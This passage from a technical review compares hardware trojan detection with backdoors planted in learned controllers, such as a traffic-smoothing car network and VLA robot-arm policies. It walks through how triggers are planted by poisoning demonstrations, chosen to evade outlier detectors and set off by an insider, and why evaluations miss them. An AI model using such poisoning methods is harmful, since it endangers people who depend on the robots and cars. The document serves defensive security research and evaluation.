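The search for suspicious logic in a design predates these recent methods. In 2010, Matthew Hicks and colleagues published an early check called unused circuit identification (UCI), which looks for logic that never makes a difference during the designers' own tests.

Suppose a trojan replaces a correct value with a wrong one when its trigger activates. If no test activates the trigger, the value leaving the trojan's logic always matches the correct value that entered it. A plain wire would give the same test results, so UCI flags the logic between the two points. A poor test suite also leaves plenty of legitimate logic unused, and UCI flags that too.

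FANCI, which Adam Waksman and colleagues published in 2013, looks for nearly unused logic and needs no test suite. For each input of a small block of logic, it estimates the fraction of cases in which changing that input alone would change the output. In a four-input AND gate, the fraction for each input is 1 in 8, because the other three must all be 1. In an XOR gate it is 1, because changing either input always changes the output. In logic that compares a 32-bit number with one secret value, each bit matters only if the other 31 match, which is about one case in two billion. FANCI flags wires whose inputs have so little influence.

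*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes the same kind of evidence in more general terms. A trigger that responds to one of many input combinations must usually depend on many signals, and a payload must be able to reach an output, so a program can search the netlist for small circuits with both properties.

Legitimate designs contain such circuits too. *ADVERSARIAL* mentions logic that switches off the clock to idle parts of a chip, and logic that engineers use only during testing. Both can be inactive almost all the time. An error handler would look much the same if no error had occurred. Engineers can therefore use a flag from one of these checks to decide where to look, but it does not prove that there is a trojan. A clean result doesn't rule out a trojan either, because researchers have since built malicious logic that passes UCI or FANCI.

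These checks suit circuit blocks that a company buys from someone else, because they need only the suspect design. They can't find a trojan that a foundry adds after the designers have checked their files.

### Designs with fewer rare nets

Designers can also make trojans easier to find by leaving fewer rare nets in the circuit. For the five shrunken designs in Jayasena and Mishra's paper on rareness reduction, MERO took 6% to 14% less time to generate tests, and TARMAC took 18% to 28% less. TARMAC gains more because it checks pairs of nets, so removing a few nets removes many pairs. Jayasena and Mishra compared coverage before and after shrinking in only one circuit, a digital-signature core, and both methods detected more trojans afterwards.

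The choice of components also affects how many trojans these tests detect. Jayasena and Mishra compared six designs for a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. The carry-lookahead adder had especially rare signals, partly because some of its paths consisted entirely of NAND gates, which are AND gates with inverted outputs. When they built two versions of an arithmetic unit with different adders, MERO and TARMAC detected many more trojans in one version than in the other.

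Designers will not choose an adder for this reason alone, since carry-lookahead adders are used for their speed. But shrinking a design is often desirable anyway, so as a precaution it has little downside. According to Jayasena and Mishra, an earlier scheme that reduced rareness by locking the circuit with a secret key had overheads of 32% in area and 56% in performance. Their evidence that smaller designs have fewer rare nets is suggestive, but it comes from only three versions of each of five designs.

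### Activated but invisible

A test can activate a trojan without producing a wrong output. In the circuit c2670, Chakraborty and colleagues' random vectors activated 92.6% of four-net triggers but exposed only 30.3% of the trojans. MERO activated 99.9% and exposed 90.2%, though its search rule does not use outputs. This is probably because MERO activates the same trigger more often under different inputs, and each activation gives the wrong value another chance to reach an output. In another circuit, c3540, however, MERO did slightly worse than random vectors on both measures, activating 87% of four-net triggers and exposing 65% of the trojans.

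Chakraborty and colleagues suggested two improvements and tried them on a small circuit. The first was to count how many nets are visible at the outputs when deciding whether to keep a flipped bit, which improved trojan coverage by 6.5%. The second was to add five points where a tester can read internal values, which improved coverage by about 4%.

Saha and colleagues consider the payload when choosing test vectors. For each trigger, they find the input bits that have the same value in every known activating vector and treat the others as unknown. They then simulate the circuit to find what values the later nets could carry, and so what errors a payload could cause there. They check which of these errors each vector would reveal, and keep a small set of vectors that together reveal all the errors found to be detectable. If a trigger has few activating vectors, they fill in the unknown bits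 at random to make more.

This raised trojan coverage by six percentage points in one circuit and by less than two in the other seven. In c3540, the final test set activated 82% of triggers and exposed 60% of trojans. In the largest circuit, it activated 57% and exposed 38%. Saha and colleagues evaluated only trojans that can affect an output, so harmless payloads do not explain the gap between activation and exposure.

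Gohil and colleagues reported only trigger coverage for DETERRENT, so their figure of 95.75% is an upper limit on how many of those trojans a tester would catch by comparing outputs. That comparison could miss a trojan that leaks a secret key through small changes in power use, because every output bit could still be correct. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* lists analog leakage among the standard kinds of payload.

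### Researchers choose the trojans they test on

Most of these evaluations are partly circular because researchers list the nets below a rareness threshold, design tests for those nets, and then score the tests on trojans whose triggers use the same nets. Chakraborty and colleagues defended this by assuming that conventional tests would detect triggers made from more common values. That assumption is reasonable for short triggers, but a trigger that combines enough ordinary nets also activates rarely.

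Tests in several of the papers partly answer this objection. Saha and colleagues also tried trojans that combine very rare nets with easily activated ones, and coverage changed with the threshold much as before. Jayasena and Mishra inserted trojans with a tool separate from their test generator and also used trojans from a public collection. Ten altered encryption circuits in that collection have triggers that depend on rarely taken branches in the design code. MERO reached none of the relevant branches in eight of the ten, even after 15 hours. Jayasena and Mishra's ATPG method reached between 20% and 100% of them.

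The ATPG method reached all of them within 11 seconds using a scan chain, which is extra wiring that lets testers load values directly into a chip's memory elements and read them back. Without a scan chain, a tester may have to find a long sequence of inputs to bring the circuit into the right state. Many of the results above assume full scan access, so they would not carry over to a chip that lacks it.

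A higher threshold puts more nets on the list, which seems to help against an attacker who avoids the rarest ones. Gohil and colleagues trained DETERRENT on nets below 0.14 and activated 99% of triggers made from nets below 0.1, so a wide list can cover a narrow one, but an attacker who chooses nets outside the list is the harder case. A higher threshold can also reduce coverage of very rare triggers. On the circuit c7552, Saha and colleagues covered these best with a threshold of 0.09 and did worse with higher thresholds because easy triggers took up more of the training sample. Jayasena and Mishra suggest that designers add by hand any signals they consider suspicious. Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) point out in *TroLL* that a trigger need not use any of the listed rare nets.

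### The need for a trusted copy

MERO, TARMAC and DETERRENT normally compute their lists of rare nets from a golden netlist. It is reasonable to assume one is available when a company designs its own chip and worries that the foundry will insert a trojan, because the company has the design it sent out. That netlist doesn't include the trojan's gates, so a test generator has to guess which rare nets the trigger will combine.

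If the trojan is already in a netlist that the tester can examine, activating it becomes easier. The trigger's output is then one of the nets the tester can target, and probably one of the rarest. Jayasena and Mishra point out that activating each rare signal just once would set off a trojan of this kind. But recognising the effect becomes harder, because the tester has no clean copy to compare with and must know from a specification what the circuit should have done. A good specification may define exactly what a processor instruction should return but include little about the internal state of a purchased block.

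A company that buys finished processors may have no netlist. Hasan and colleagues worked around this by taking their rare events from a different processor. This works to the extent that the processors handle the same kinds of events, but the search could still miss an event unique to the purchased chip.

### Measuring power

A trojan is a physical circuit, and its gates draw current when their values change. By measuring the current, a tester might notice the extra gates even if the trojan never fully activates and no output is wrong. Time delays can also reveal a trojan. Researchers call these methods side-channel analysis.

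The signal is hard to detect because it is tiny. *MERS*, by Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, describes looking for a change of billionths of an ampere or less in a chip that draws tens of amperes. Chips of the same design also differ from one another. In one older manufacturing process, leakage power varied by a factor of 20 and delays by 30%. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that output tests suit very small trojans and power measurements suit large ones, with a rough dividing line at 0.1% of the chip's area.

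Huang and colleagues adapted MERO to make small trojans stand out more. They measure a trojan's effect as the number of extra value changes it causes, divided by the total number of changes in the clean circuit. Their test generator, MERS, is designed to switch each rare net from its common value to its rare one at least N times, using pairs of successive vectors. Gates attached to those nets then switch more often, even if the full trigger never occurs.

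On average across eight benchmark circuits, MERS raised the maximum number of extra signal changes caused by a trojan with an eight-net trigger by 31% compared with random vectors. It raised the trojan's maximum share of all signal changes by only 19%, because it also increased switching in the rest of the circuit. Huang and colleagues then reordered the vectors so that successive ones differed in as few input bits as possible, which keeps most of the circuit from switching. This raised the maximum share by 108% compared with random vectors. A slower method that simulated each pair of vectors raised it by 97% for eight-net triggers, but by 152% for four-net triggers, compared with 138% for simple reordering.

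A doubled signal can still be too small to measure. For random vectors, the trojan's largest share of the changes was between about 0.5% and 3% in circuits with only 1,000 to 6,500 nets. The same few gates would account for a far smaller share in a chip with millions of nets. Huang and colleagues also counted changes in simulation rather than measuring current in real chips, so their results show a stronger signal but not how often a tester would recognise it amid ordinary variation.

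### Imaging the chip

A tester can also take a chip apart, photograph each layer under a microscope, and compare the images with the intended layout. This can reveal added gates whatever triggers them, and it needs no test vectors. But it destroys the chip, and Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2009 that checking one chip could take months.

The result applies only to the chip examined. If an attacker altered 1% of a production run, a tester who imaged ten randomly chosen chips would find no altered ones about 90% of the time. But altering only some chips would usually require an expensive second set of the masks that print the circuit's layers. An attacker at a foundry might therefore have to alter the whole run, in which case any single chip would be representative.

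Smaller features make imaging harder. According to Liu, Jayasena and colleagues, the smallest process at which anyone had publicly reconstructed a whole chip's netlist was 14 nanometres, and researchers had demonstrated trojan detection from images only down to 20 nanometres. Manufacturers were already making 3-nanometre chips. Even a sharp image may not show a swap between the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues identified. The swap would still change what the circuit computes, so a test vector that reached it could reveal the wrong output.

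## State triggers in robot policies and what has been shown

A chip trojan's trigger is a combination of values that the chip's own nets can carry. Similarly, some backdoors in learned controllers are triggered by readings that the system's own sensors can produce. Researchers demonstrated such backdoors in simulated traffic several years before anyone reported one on a robot arm.

### A trigger made of speeds and distances

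When people drive around a single-lane ring, small differences in speed grow into waves in which cars repeatedly stop and start. One self-driving car can smooth out these waves. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a network to control such a car on a simulated 230-metre ring. The car removed the waves in about 50 seconds, using only its own speed and position and those of the car in front.

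They then retrained the network to misbehave at particular combinations of these readings. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the network and later drives the car in front, and so can create the right combination on the road. One backdoor causes a crash so that the attacker can claim insurance. Its trigger is centred on speeds of 4.02 metres per second for the self-driving car and 1.99 for the attacker's car, with a gap of 2.36 metres between them. A clean network brakes in this situation, but the backdoored one accelerates.

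Wang and colleagues tried the attack in 20 traffic simulations, and it caused a crash in every one. In the run they describe most fully, the self-driving car was 2.17 metres behind the attacker's car and 1.76 metres per second faster when the trigger took effect, and it hit the attacker's car a second later. With a clean network, the car braked hard from the same position and avoided the collision. On a two-lane ring, the backdoored car crashed even though it barely accelerated, because failing to brake is enough to cause a crash at such a short distance.

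A second backdoor was triggered by a more ordinary situation, in which both cars were moving at between 3 and 4 metres per second, about 12 metres apart. The backdoored car braked sharply where a clean one would have accelerated gently, and the traffic waves returned about 25 seconds later.

When the attacker's car drove normally, the network with the crash backdoor earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean network. Testing how well the network smoothed traffic would therefore not have revealed the backdoor.

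Speeds and distances vary continuously, and no driver could reproduce three exact values, so the trigger has to cover a region of similar states. In one run, the self-driving car crashed after the trigger took effect at 3.38 metres per second with a gap of 2.78 metres. Once the car enters the region that triggers a crash, it stays there because the gap only shrinks.

### Keeping the trigger close to genuine data

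Wang and colleagues wanted triggers that would not stand out in the training data. They measured how unusual a state x is by its Mahalanobis distance from the genuine readings:

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)).

Here m is the average of the genuine readings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. A short gap at high speed can therefore have a large distance even if short gaps and high speeds are each common. The researchers required triggers to fall within the distance that contains 99% of the genuine data. They reported that this limit was 26.98 and that the distance was 15.48 for the centre of the congestion trigger and 8.8 for the centre of the crash trigger.

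This check excludes only the most extreme 1% of states, so a trigger that passes can still be uncommon. The crash trigger is a near-collision, with one car closing fast on another about two metres ahead. A tester who simulated sudden braking at close range might have found it.

The researchers then tried two outlier tests on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples. Both tests examine a network's internal activity as it processes the training data. The first, spectral signatures, checks for a direction in that activity that separates poisoned samples from the rest. The trigger samples fell within the range of the genuine ones. The second, activation clustering, divides the activity into two groups and scores how distinct they are. A much higher score for the poisoned data than for genuine data alone would have suggested poisoning, but the scores were 0.75 and 0.74.

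Activation clustering also failed on a much cruder trigger, so the naturalness of the trigger may not explain these failures. In *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the trigger was a patch in the corner of a video-game screen, and the method did not separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones even when 10% of the samples carried the patch. Kiourti and colleagues point out that the method assumes a network produces each output on clean inputs for one reason, while a game-playing network may make the same move for several reasons. The same could be true of a network that controls braking. Both tests also require the training data, which the buyer in the traffic scenario would not have because the attacker supplies a finished network.

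### Triggers that belong to the environment

Ashcraft and Karra (2021) named and defined this kind of trigger in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern within the set of observations that an environment can produce, and what they call a simple trigger is a pattern outside that set. In a game with a ball and a paddle, a particular combination of ball speed, direction and position would be an in-distribution trigger. A greyed-out corner of the screen would be a simple trigger, because the game never draws one.

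The demonstration used a grid game where an agent has to reach a green square without stepping into lava. Every map has a river of lava and a line of three more lava squares. The trigger is present when the line and the river form a cross or a T. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger, and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

In a second game, four agents had to surround another one. The researchers trained one of the four to stop a step short of the capture, and it often did. This trigger arises from several agents' movements during normal play, so no attacker needs to be present to create it.

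Ashcraft and Karra suggested that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect because many detectors look for anomalies, but they did not test any detectors. Their definition also depends only on which observations are possible, regardless of how often they occur. A pattern that appears in one episode in ten and one that appears in one episode in a million are both in-distribution, but ordinary use would soon reveal a backdoor triggered by the more common pattern.

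Researchers have since planted triggers of this kind in VLA policies. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of an object in the scene as the trigger, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. Guo and colleagues' State Backdoor uses the robot's own state, so the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) puts it in a separate category.

### The State Backdoor experiments

The trigger in State Backdoor is a small shift in the arm's six starting joint angles. Guo and colleagues found it with an automated search that favoured small shifts, since the search could otherwise produce a starting pose that looked unnatural. They do not report the size of the shift in degrees or how close to the trigger pose the arm must be for the backdoor to activate.

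They used the SO-101, a low-cost arm with 3D-printable parts, and five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg into a hole, and pushing a tennis ball between two others. They poisoned only about ten of the 100 demonstrations for each task, but that 10% share is much larger than the roughly 1% in Bühler and Schutera's experiment.

The researchers tested five policies. SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA are VLA models that developers usually fine-tune. ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller and can be trained from scratch, and the backdoor also worked when the researchers trained them that way. They report 100 trials per task. The success rates in the table below are averages over the five tasks, and the last column gives the lowest and highest per-task attack success rates.

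| Policy | Success after clean training | Success after poisoned training, ordinary start | Attack success from the trigger pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 82.6% | 81.3% | 92.1–98.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88.1% | 87.3% | 90.4–94.0% |
| SmolVLA | 91.3% | 88.8% | 89.5–92.3% |
| π0 | 98.3% | 96.1% | 94.3–96.1% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 91.8% | 92.1–95.4% |

Attack success here means that the arm failed its task, such as by not getting the block into its container or by leaving the tennis ball almost where it was. The poisoned ACT policy failed about 19% of the time from an ordinary start and at least 92% of the time from the trigger pose. The researchers did not report how a clean policy performs from the trigger pose, so some of the failures there could come from the pose being unfamiliar.

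The small losses in ordinary performance are harder to interpret. The largest was 3.7 points, for π0 on the block task. With 100 trials per setting, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two success rates near 90% by about four points, yet all 25 differences lie between a fall of 3.7 points and a rise of 0.1. A figure such as 98.3% also cannot come from 100 pass-or-fail trials. Averaging over several larger sets of trials could explain both oddities, but the paper does not mention doing this. The main result is far too large for this to matter, but the claim that poisoning lowers ordinary performance by only a point or two is less secure.

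### Weaker results in simulation

Guo and colleagues also tested the attack in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for robot policies. The attack succeeded 81.5% to 90.1% of the time on three of the four task groups. On the fourth, which contains longer tasks, it succeeded 82.5% to 89.0% of the time against the three larger policies, but 45.7% against ACT and 43.2% against Diffusion Policy.

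These last two figures are below the policies' ordinary failure rates. After poisoning, ACT failed 51.7% of the long tasks from an ordinary start, without any trigger, and Diffusion Policy failed 53.9%. If attack success is the share of triggered episodes that end in failure, as the paper defines it, both policies failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. Either the backdoor had no effect in these two cases or the researchers counted success differently in simulation. They do not comment on the discrepancy.

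Ordinary success rates also changed more in simulation than on the real arm. Poisoning appeared to raise OpenVLA's success on one group of tasks by 6.8 points and to lower SmolVLA's by 6.6 points. There is no obvious reason for poisoned data to improve a policy, so differences of this size are probably noise.

The researchers compared their trigger with two attacks that use visible objects, BadVLA and TrojanRobot. On the real arm, BadVLA caused failure in 54% to 76% of triggered episodes and TrojanRobot in 36% to 71%. The researchers attribute this to the way an object's appearance changes with lighting and viewpoint, while joint readings stay the same. In simulation, where such changes matter less, the three attacks performed about equally well, which fits this explanation. But their version of BadVLA may have been weak. It reached at most 89% in LIBERO, while Zhou and colleagues, who created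 BadVLA, reported close to 100%.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, re-ran State Backdoor on SmolVLA, using two public datasets from a similar six-jointed arm and poisoning 20% of the demonstrations. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on a cube-sorting dataset and 74% on a pick-and-place dataset. Success meant that the first movement the network predicted was close to the failing movement the attack was meant to produce, and it was measured on 100 recorded moments, not on a moving arm. The re-run confirms that the network learned the association but does not show how often a real task would fail.

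### Which input carries the trigger?

An arm in an unusual pose also looks different in the camera images, so a policy could learn to recognise the trigger pose from those images without using the joint readings. Guo and colleagues' trials on the real arm do not show which input the policy used, because the readings and the view of the arm changed together. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's re-run, the images were recordings and could not show a new pose, so SmolVLA must have responded to the altered readings.

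In its standard form, *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) takes one camera image and a written instruction and has no input for joint readings. Yet Guo and colleagues report attack success of at least 92% against it on every real task. Their general description of a VLA policy includes a component that processes the robot's state, but they do not explain how they supplied that state to OpenVLA.

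The trigger could have reached the network in at least three ways. The model may have been a modified version of OpenVLA with an extra input. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one such version, OpenVLA-OFT, in which a small added network converts the joint readings into a form the language model can use. The readings may instead have been written into the instruction as text. Syeda and Elmahallawy did this when they tested their own attacks on OpenVLA, and they caution that the results do not show that a trigger in the joint readings carries over to that model. Or the arm's pose may have reached OpenVLA only through the image.

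In the last case, the OpenVLA result would involve a visual trigger, though an unusual one with no added object, and a defence that examines images might work against it. The other four policies do not raise this difficulty, but the OpenVLA figures are weak evidence for a trigger in the joint readings until somebody explains the set-up.

It is also unclear how the failure lasts once the arm moves away from its starting pose. Most recent VLA policies receive only the current reading, so the trigger might disappear from the policy's input after the first chunk of movements. The failure could persist if that chunk left the arm somewhere from which the policy couldn't recover, or if the triggered region were wide. Guo and colleagues describe the policy's input as the initial state in one place and the current state in another, and do not discuss how the effect continues.

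### Who could set the pose?

The attack requires someone to get altered recordings into the training data and someone to later start the arm from the trigger pose. The attacker doesn't need to know which policy the victim will train, since attack success varied by less than five points across the policies Guo and colleagues used to search for the trigger. They assume the arm is put in the trigger pose by a maintenance technician who has legitimate access to it and routinely resets its joints during calibration.

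This is plausible for a laboratory or factory that records its own demonstrations, because one insider might be able to do both. It is less plausible for public datasets, because a stranger who uploads poisoned recordings has no access to the arms of the people who download them. The stranger would need an accomplice on site or have to wait for an arm to start near the trigger pose by chance. The attacker in the traffic study has an easier task, since anyone can drive in front of another car.

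Guo and colleagues reply that a visible trigger would also require inside help, because robots often work in closed workshops where only staff could place an object. This fairly answers someone who prefers visual attacks, but it does not make either attack easy.

They also argue that control over the starting state is a common assumption in earlier research. Two of the works they cite do not support this, because the attacker does not choose the state in which the system starts. The trigger in *TrojDRL* is a patch on a screen, and Wang and colleagues' attacker creates the trigger in the middle of a drive.

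A simple routine that moves the arm to a fixed home position before each task could also defeat the attack, because it would erase whatever pose the technician left. The researchers did not test this. They observe that an arm's initial state tends to stay the same across different environments, and count this as an advantage because it makes the trigger reliable. But a consistent starting position is also easy for the control software to enforce or check. If the home position were itself the trigger pose, the arm would fail nearly every task and staff would soon investigate.

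A technician with tools could sabotage the arm in simpler ways, but a backdoor damages no part of the machine and makes the failure look like the policy's own mistake. It is an open question whether staff would notice the pose. The paper's only evidence that the pose is inconspicuous is photographs, and it reports no test with human observers.

### Three defences that failed

Guo and colleagues tried three existing defences, none of them designed for VLA policies. Two act only on images, so they were very unlikely to work against a trigger in the joint readings.

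Image compression is meant to destroy visual triggers by discarding fine detail. At 50% image quality, the state-triggered attack still succeeded 86% of the time, while the policy's ordinary performance dropped considerably. The attack's survival is expected, because compression does not change the joint readings. *TrustVLA* (2026) found that BadVLA's visual trigger also survived JPEG compression, with attack success at 99.9% or higher, so surviving compression is not unique to state triggers.

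Semantic Shield uses knowledge from a language model to keep a network's visual attention on meaningful parts of the scene. Average attack success barely fell, from 90.0% to 89.7%. Guo and colleagues say the defence failed because, like compression, it does not affect the robot's state.

The third defence, fine-pruning, is more informative because it alters the network and could in principle remove any kind of backdoor. Attack success stayed above 90% when the researchers pruned up to 10% of the network. Ordinary performance worsened as they pruned more, so they considered further pruning impractical.

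However, Guo and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of the method than the usual one. Wang and colleagues describe it as removing dormant neurons, which stay inactive on ordinary inputs, combined with further training. Guo and colleagues describe removing neurons with large weights and don't mention further training. Further training could matter, because in their separate experiment on using the trigger to watermark datasets, long fine-tuning gradually weakened the learned association.

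The three tests show that image defences miss a trigger outside the images, and that mild pruning did not remove this particular trigger. None of them examined the joint readings, either in the training data or while the robot was running, so most of the question remains open.

### Common in training, absent from evaluation

With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, about ten of the 100 recordings for each task contain the trigger. That share equals Gohil and colleagues' threshold for a single rare net and is far higher than the probability of a typical trigger that combines several nets. The trigger pose is rare only when the finished policy is evaluated, because the arm always begins those trials from its ordinary pose. Repeating these trials would not help. A random test vector has some chance of activating a hardware trojan, but a trial that always starts from the same pose has no chance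 of activating the backdoor if that pose lies outside the triggered region.

Someone who holds the training data has an advantage over the chip tester, who has no record of the trigger, because a list of the 100 starting poses would include the poisoned ones. Guo and colleagues did not report whether those poses stand out, which depends on how large the shift is compared with the natural variation in where people place the arm before recording. A two-degree shift would be conspicuous if the other starting poses agreed to within half a degree, but easy to miss if they varied by five. The traffic study is a reason for caution because its triggers were deliberately chosen to fall within the spread of genuine data.

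Once the trigger is active, its effect is much easier to see. In their re-run, Syeda and Elmahallawy used an outlier test to compare the movements the network predicted under the trigger with those it predicted on ordinary inputs. The test was set to flag about 10% of ordinary movements by mistake, and it flagged 98% of the triggered movements in the cube-sorting dataset and 96% in the other dataset. But Syeda and Elmahallawy knew the trigger and supplied it to the network, while a tester who does not know it must first start the arm from the right pose.

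## Which starting states are rare, and which are only untested

Whether the trigger pose of Guo and colleagues is rare depends on where one looks for it. A starting state can be rare in deployment, meaning that the robot seldom begins a task there. It can be rare in the training data, meaning that few demonstrations begin there. Or it can be absent from the test distribution, the starting conditions that an evaluation samples. People tend to record demonstrations, test the arm and use it from much the same position, so a pose that is unusual in one of these ways is often unusual in the others. A planted trigger is an exception because it is fairly common in the training data but absent from ordinary tests.

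Robotics researchers often call a starting state unusual relative to the training data. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), for example, changes a simulated arm's starting joint positions and describes the new poses as outside the demonstration distribution. A clean policy may do badly from such a pose because no demonstration covered it. A trigger pose can't be wholly outside the training data, because the network learns the backdoor from examples that contain it. A tester who tried only poses absent from the training set would therefore skip the poisoned ones, and would find the backdoor only if the triggered region extended well beyond them. Testing only absent poses makes more sense for a tester who has just the clean part of the data, such as a laboratory that recorded its own demonstrations but downloaded the base model.

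How often an arm starts in a given pose in deployment depends on how people run it. The starting pose varies little if software sends the arm home before every task, but a robot that does several jobs in a row starts each one wherever the last one ended. This happens in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark used in *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where the robot gets up to five instructions in sequence and the physical state carries over between them. These frequencies matter little to an attacker who can reach the arm and set the trigger pose whenever they want a failure.

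### A trigger chosen to look ordinary

A trojan designer who uses rare nets wants values with a low signal probability, which random inputs seldom produce, so that the trojan stays dormant during testing. Guo and colleagues did not need an extreme pose to achieve this, because if every test starts from the usual pose, even a small shift can take the arm outside what the tests cover. A large shift might also attract attention, so their search favoured small ones.

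Testing only the most unusual poses, by analogy with rare-net methods, can miss a pose trigger. MERO can target rare values because the trojans it looks for use those values, but a pose trigger may lie close to the usual pose. Suppose a hypothetical trigger shifts each joint by 5 degrees from its usual angle, with a tolerance of 2 degrees. A test in which every joint starts at least 20 degrees from its usual angle would never activate this trigger, however many poses it included.

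Extreme poses are still worth some trials, because an attacker who expects nobody to be watching doesn't need a natural-looking trigger. But the published trigger is a reason to start near the usual pose, in a part of the joint space that is easy to reach but that standard evaluations mostly don't cover.

### LIBERO's fixed starts

Guo and colleagues also ran their attack on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 50 fixed starting states for each task. According to *Adapt3R* (2025), these states specify the poses of the robot and every object so that evaluation is deterministic. The usual evaluation covers four groups of ten tasks and runs each state once, for a total of 2,000 episodes. Ma and colleagues trained a policy that succeeded in 1,935 of them (about 97%), but in only 61% of episodes when an extended version of the benchmark changed the robot's starting state.

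Larger evaluations often add episodes without adding starting states. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran the standard tasks three times with different random seeds, for 6,000 episodes per policy. To study changes in cameras and other hardware, *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 881,500 episodes on nine policies, all from the same 2,000 stored states.

Those starting states can also be very similar. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, measured how much they vary in LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in which the robot picks up a named object. In six of the ten tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 states. In the other four, it moves by at most 1.9 centimetres. The positions are also within 4.8 millimetres of positions in the training demonstrations, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a policy can repeat those demonstrations.

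Ide and colleagues then moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres. Some placements might have made a task impossible, so they kept only those where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. Two policies with almost the same standard score turned out to be very different:

| Policy | Success from the standard starts | Success with the object moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
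| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

In one task, X-VLA went from succeeding in every episode to failing in every episode after a move of 8 centimetres. Training can also change a policy's behaviour outside the tested states without affecting its score. When Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on one task, it still succeeded in 100% of episodes from the standard starts, but its success rate at the other placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

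Nobody had planted a backdoor in these policies. The experiment moved objects but left the arm's starting pose alone, so its percentages are weak evidence of how policies respond to a shifted pose. But it does show that a policy with a near-perfect LIBERO score can behave in almost any way when objects are a few centimetres from their tested positions. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) makes the more general point that a policy can overfit to a benchmark's test distribution, which may be a narrow part of the range the training data covers, or to a fixed test set, which is a single sample from that distribution.

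### Trials on physical arms

Evaluations on real robots are much smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested policies on physical robots. These papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. *PhAIL*'s own benchmark used about 35 episodes for each combination of policy and object.

Other recent studies ran similar numbers of trials. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) used 30 trials per method on each task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested each trained policy 64 times on picking and placing, 60 times on pushing a cube, and 20 times each on opening and closing a drawer. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 physical trials per task, policy and condition, along with 200 in simulation. Guo and colleagues'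 100 trials per task are therefore a lot for this field.

It is harder to find out which starting poses these trials covered. The 30-trial study used manual resets and varied the objects' positions, with no mention of varying the arm's starting joint positions. If Guo and colleagues are right that an arm's initial state seldom changes, then for many arms, dozens of trials cover only one starting pose, apart from small positioning errors. Some evaluations cover more starting poses by accident. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, the arm moves several objects from one bin to another in each episode, so it presumably starts every pick after the first from a slightly different pose.

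Details that evaluators hold constant can greatly affect a policy's performance. Arkhangelskiy found that one policy's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or opposite sides. An evaluation using only one of these layouts would have missed the difference.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p when its starting state comes from the test distribution. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression that gives the chance of missing a circuit trigger with n random vectors. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

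p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

For 500 trials the limit is just under 0.6%. The table gives the limit for other numbers of trials, with an example evaluation of each size. The policies in these studies sometimes failed, so the middle column shows the limit that would have applied if they had never failed.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Example of an evaluation this size |
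|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | each drawer task in *Beyond Imitation* |
| 30 | 9.5% | each task in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* |
| 50 | 5.8% | each physical task and condition at the Toyota Research Institute |
| 100 | 3.0% | each task in the experiments of Guo and colleagues |
| 500 | 0.6% | one group of ten LIBERO tasks |

Even a rough estimate of the success rate takes many trials when a policy sometimes fails. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that getting within ten points takes about 100 real trials. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

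The limit of 0.6% applies only to starting states drawn from the test distribution. An evaluation estimates an average over whatever distribution of conditions the evaluators sampled, which *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes explicit by writing that distribution into the definition of performance. For a backdoored policy, let R be the triggered region, P(R) the probability that a test start falls inside it, and a the attack success rate there. Then

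p ≥ a × P(R).

If a is 90%, a perfect record over 500 trials implies that P(R) is below about 0.7%. This bound is useful if the test sampled poses widely, but not if every trial starts from the usual pose and R lies elsewhere, because P(R) is then zero. The policy could have a failure rate of 0.6% in the test and 90% when a technician sets the trigger pose. *Physical AI* notes that such bounds do not establish robustness to a shift in the distribution.

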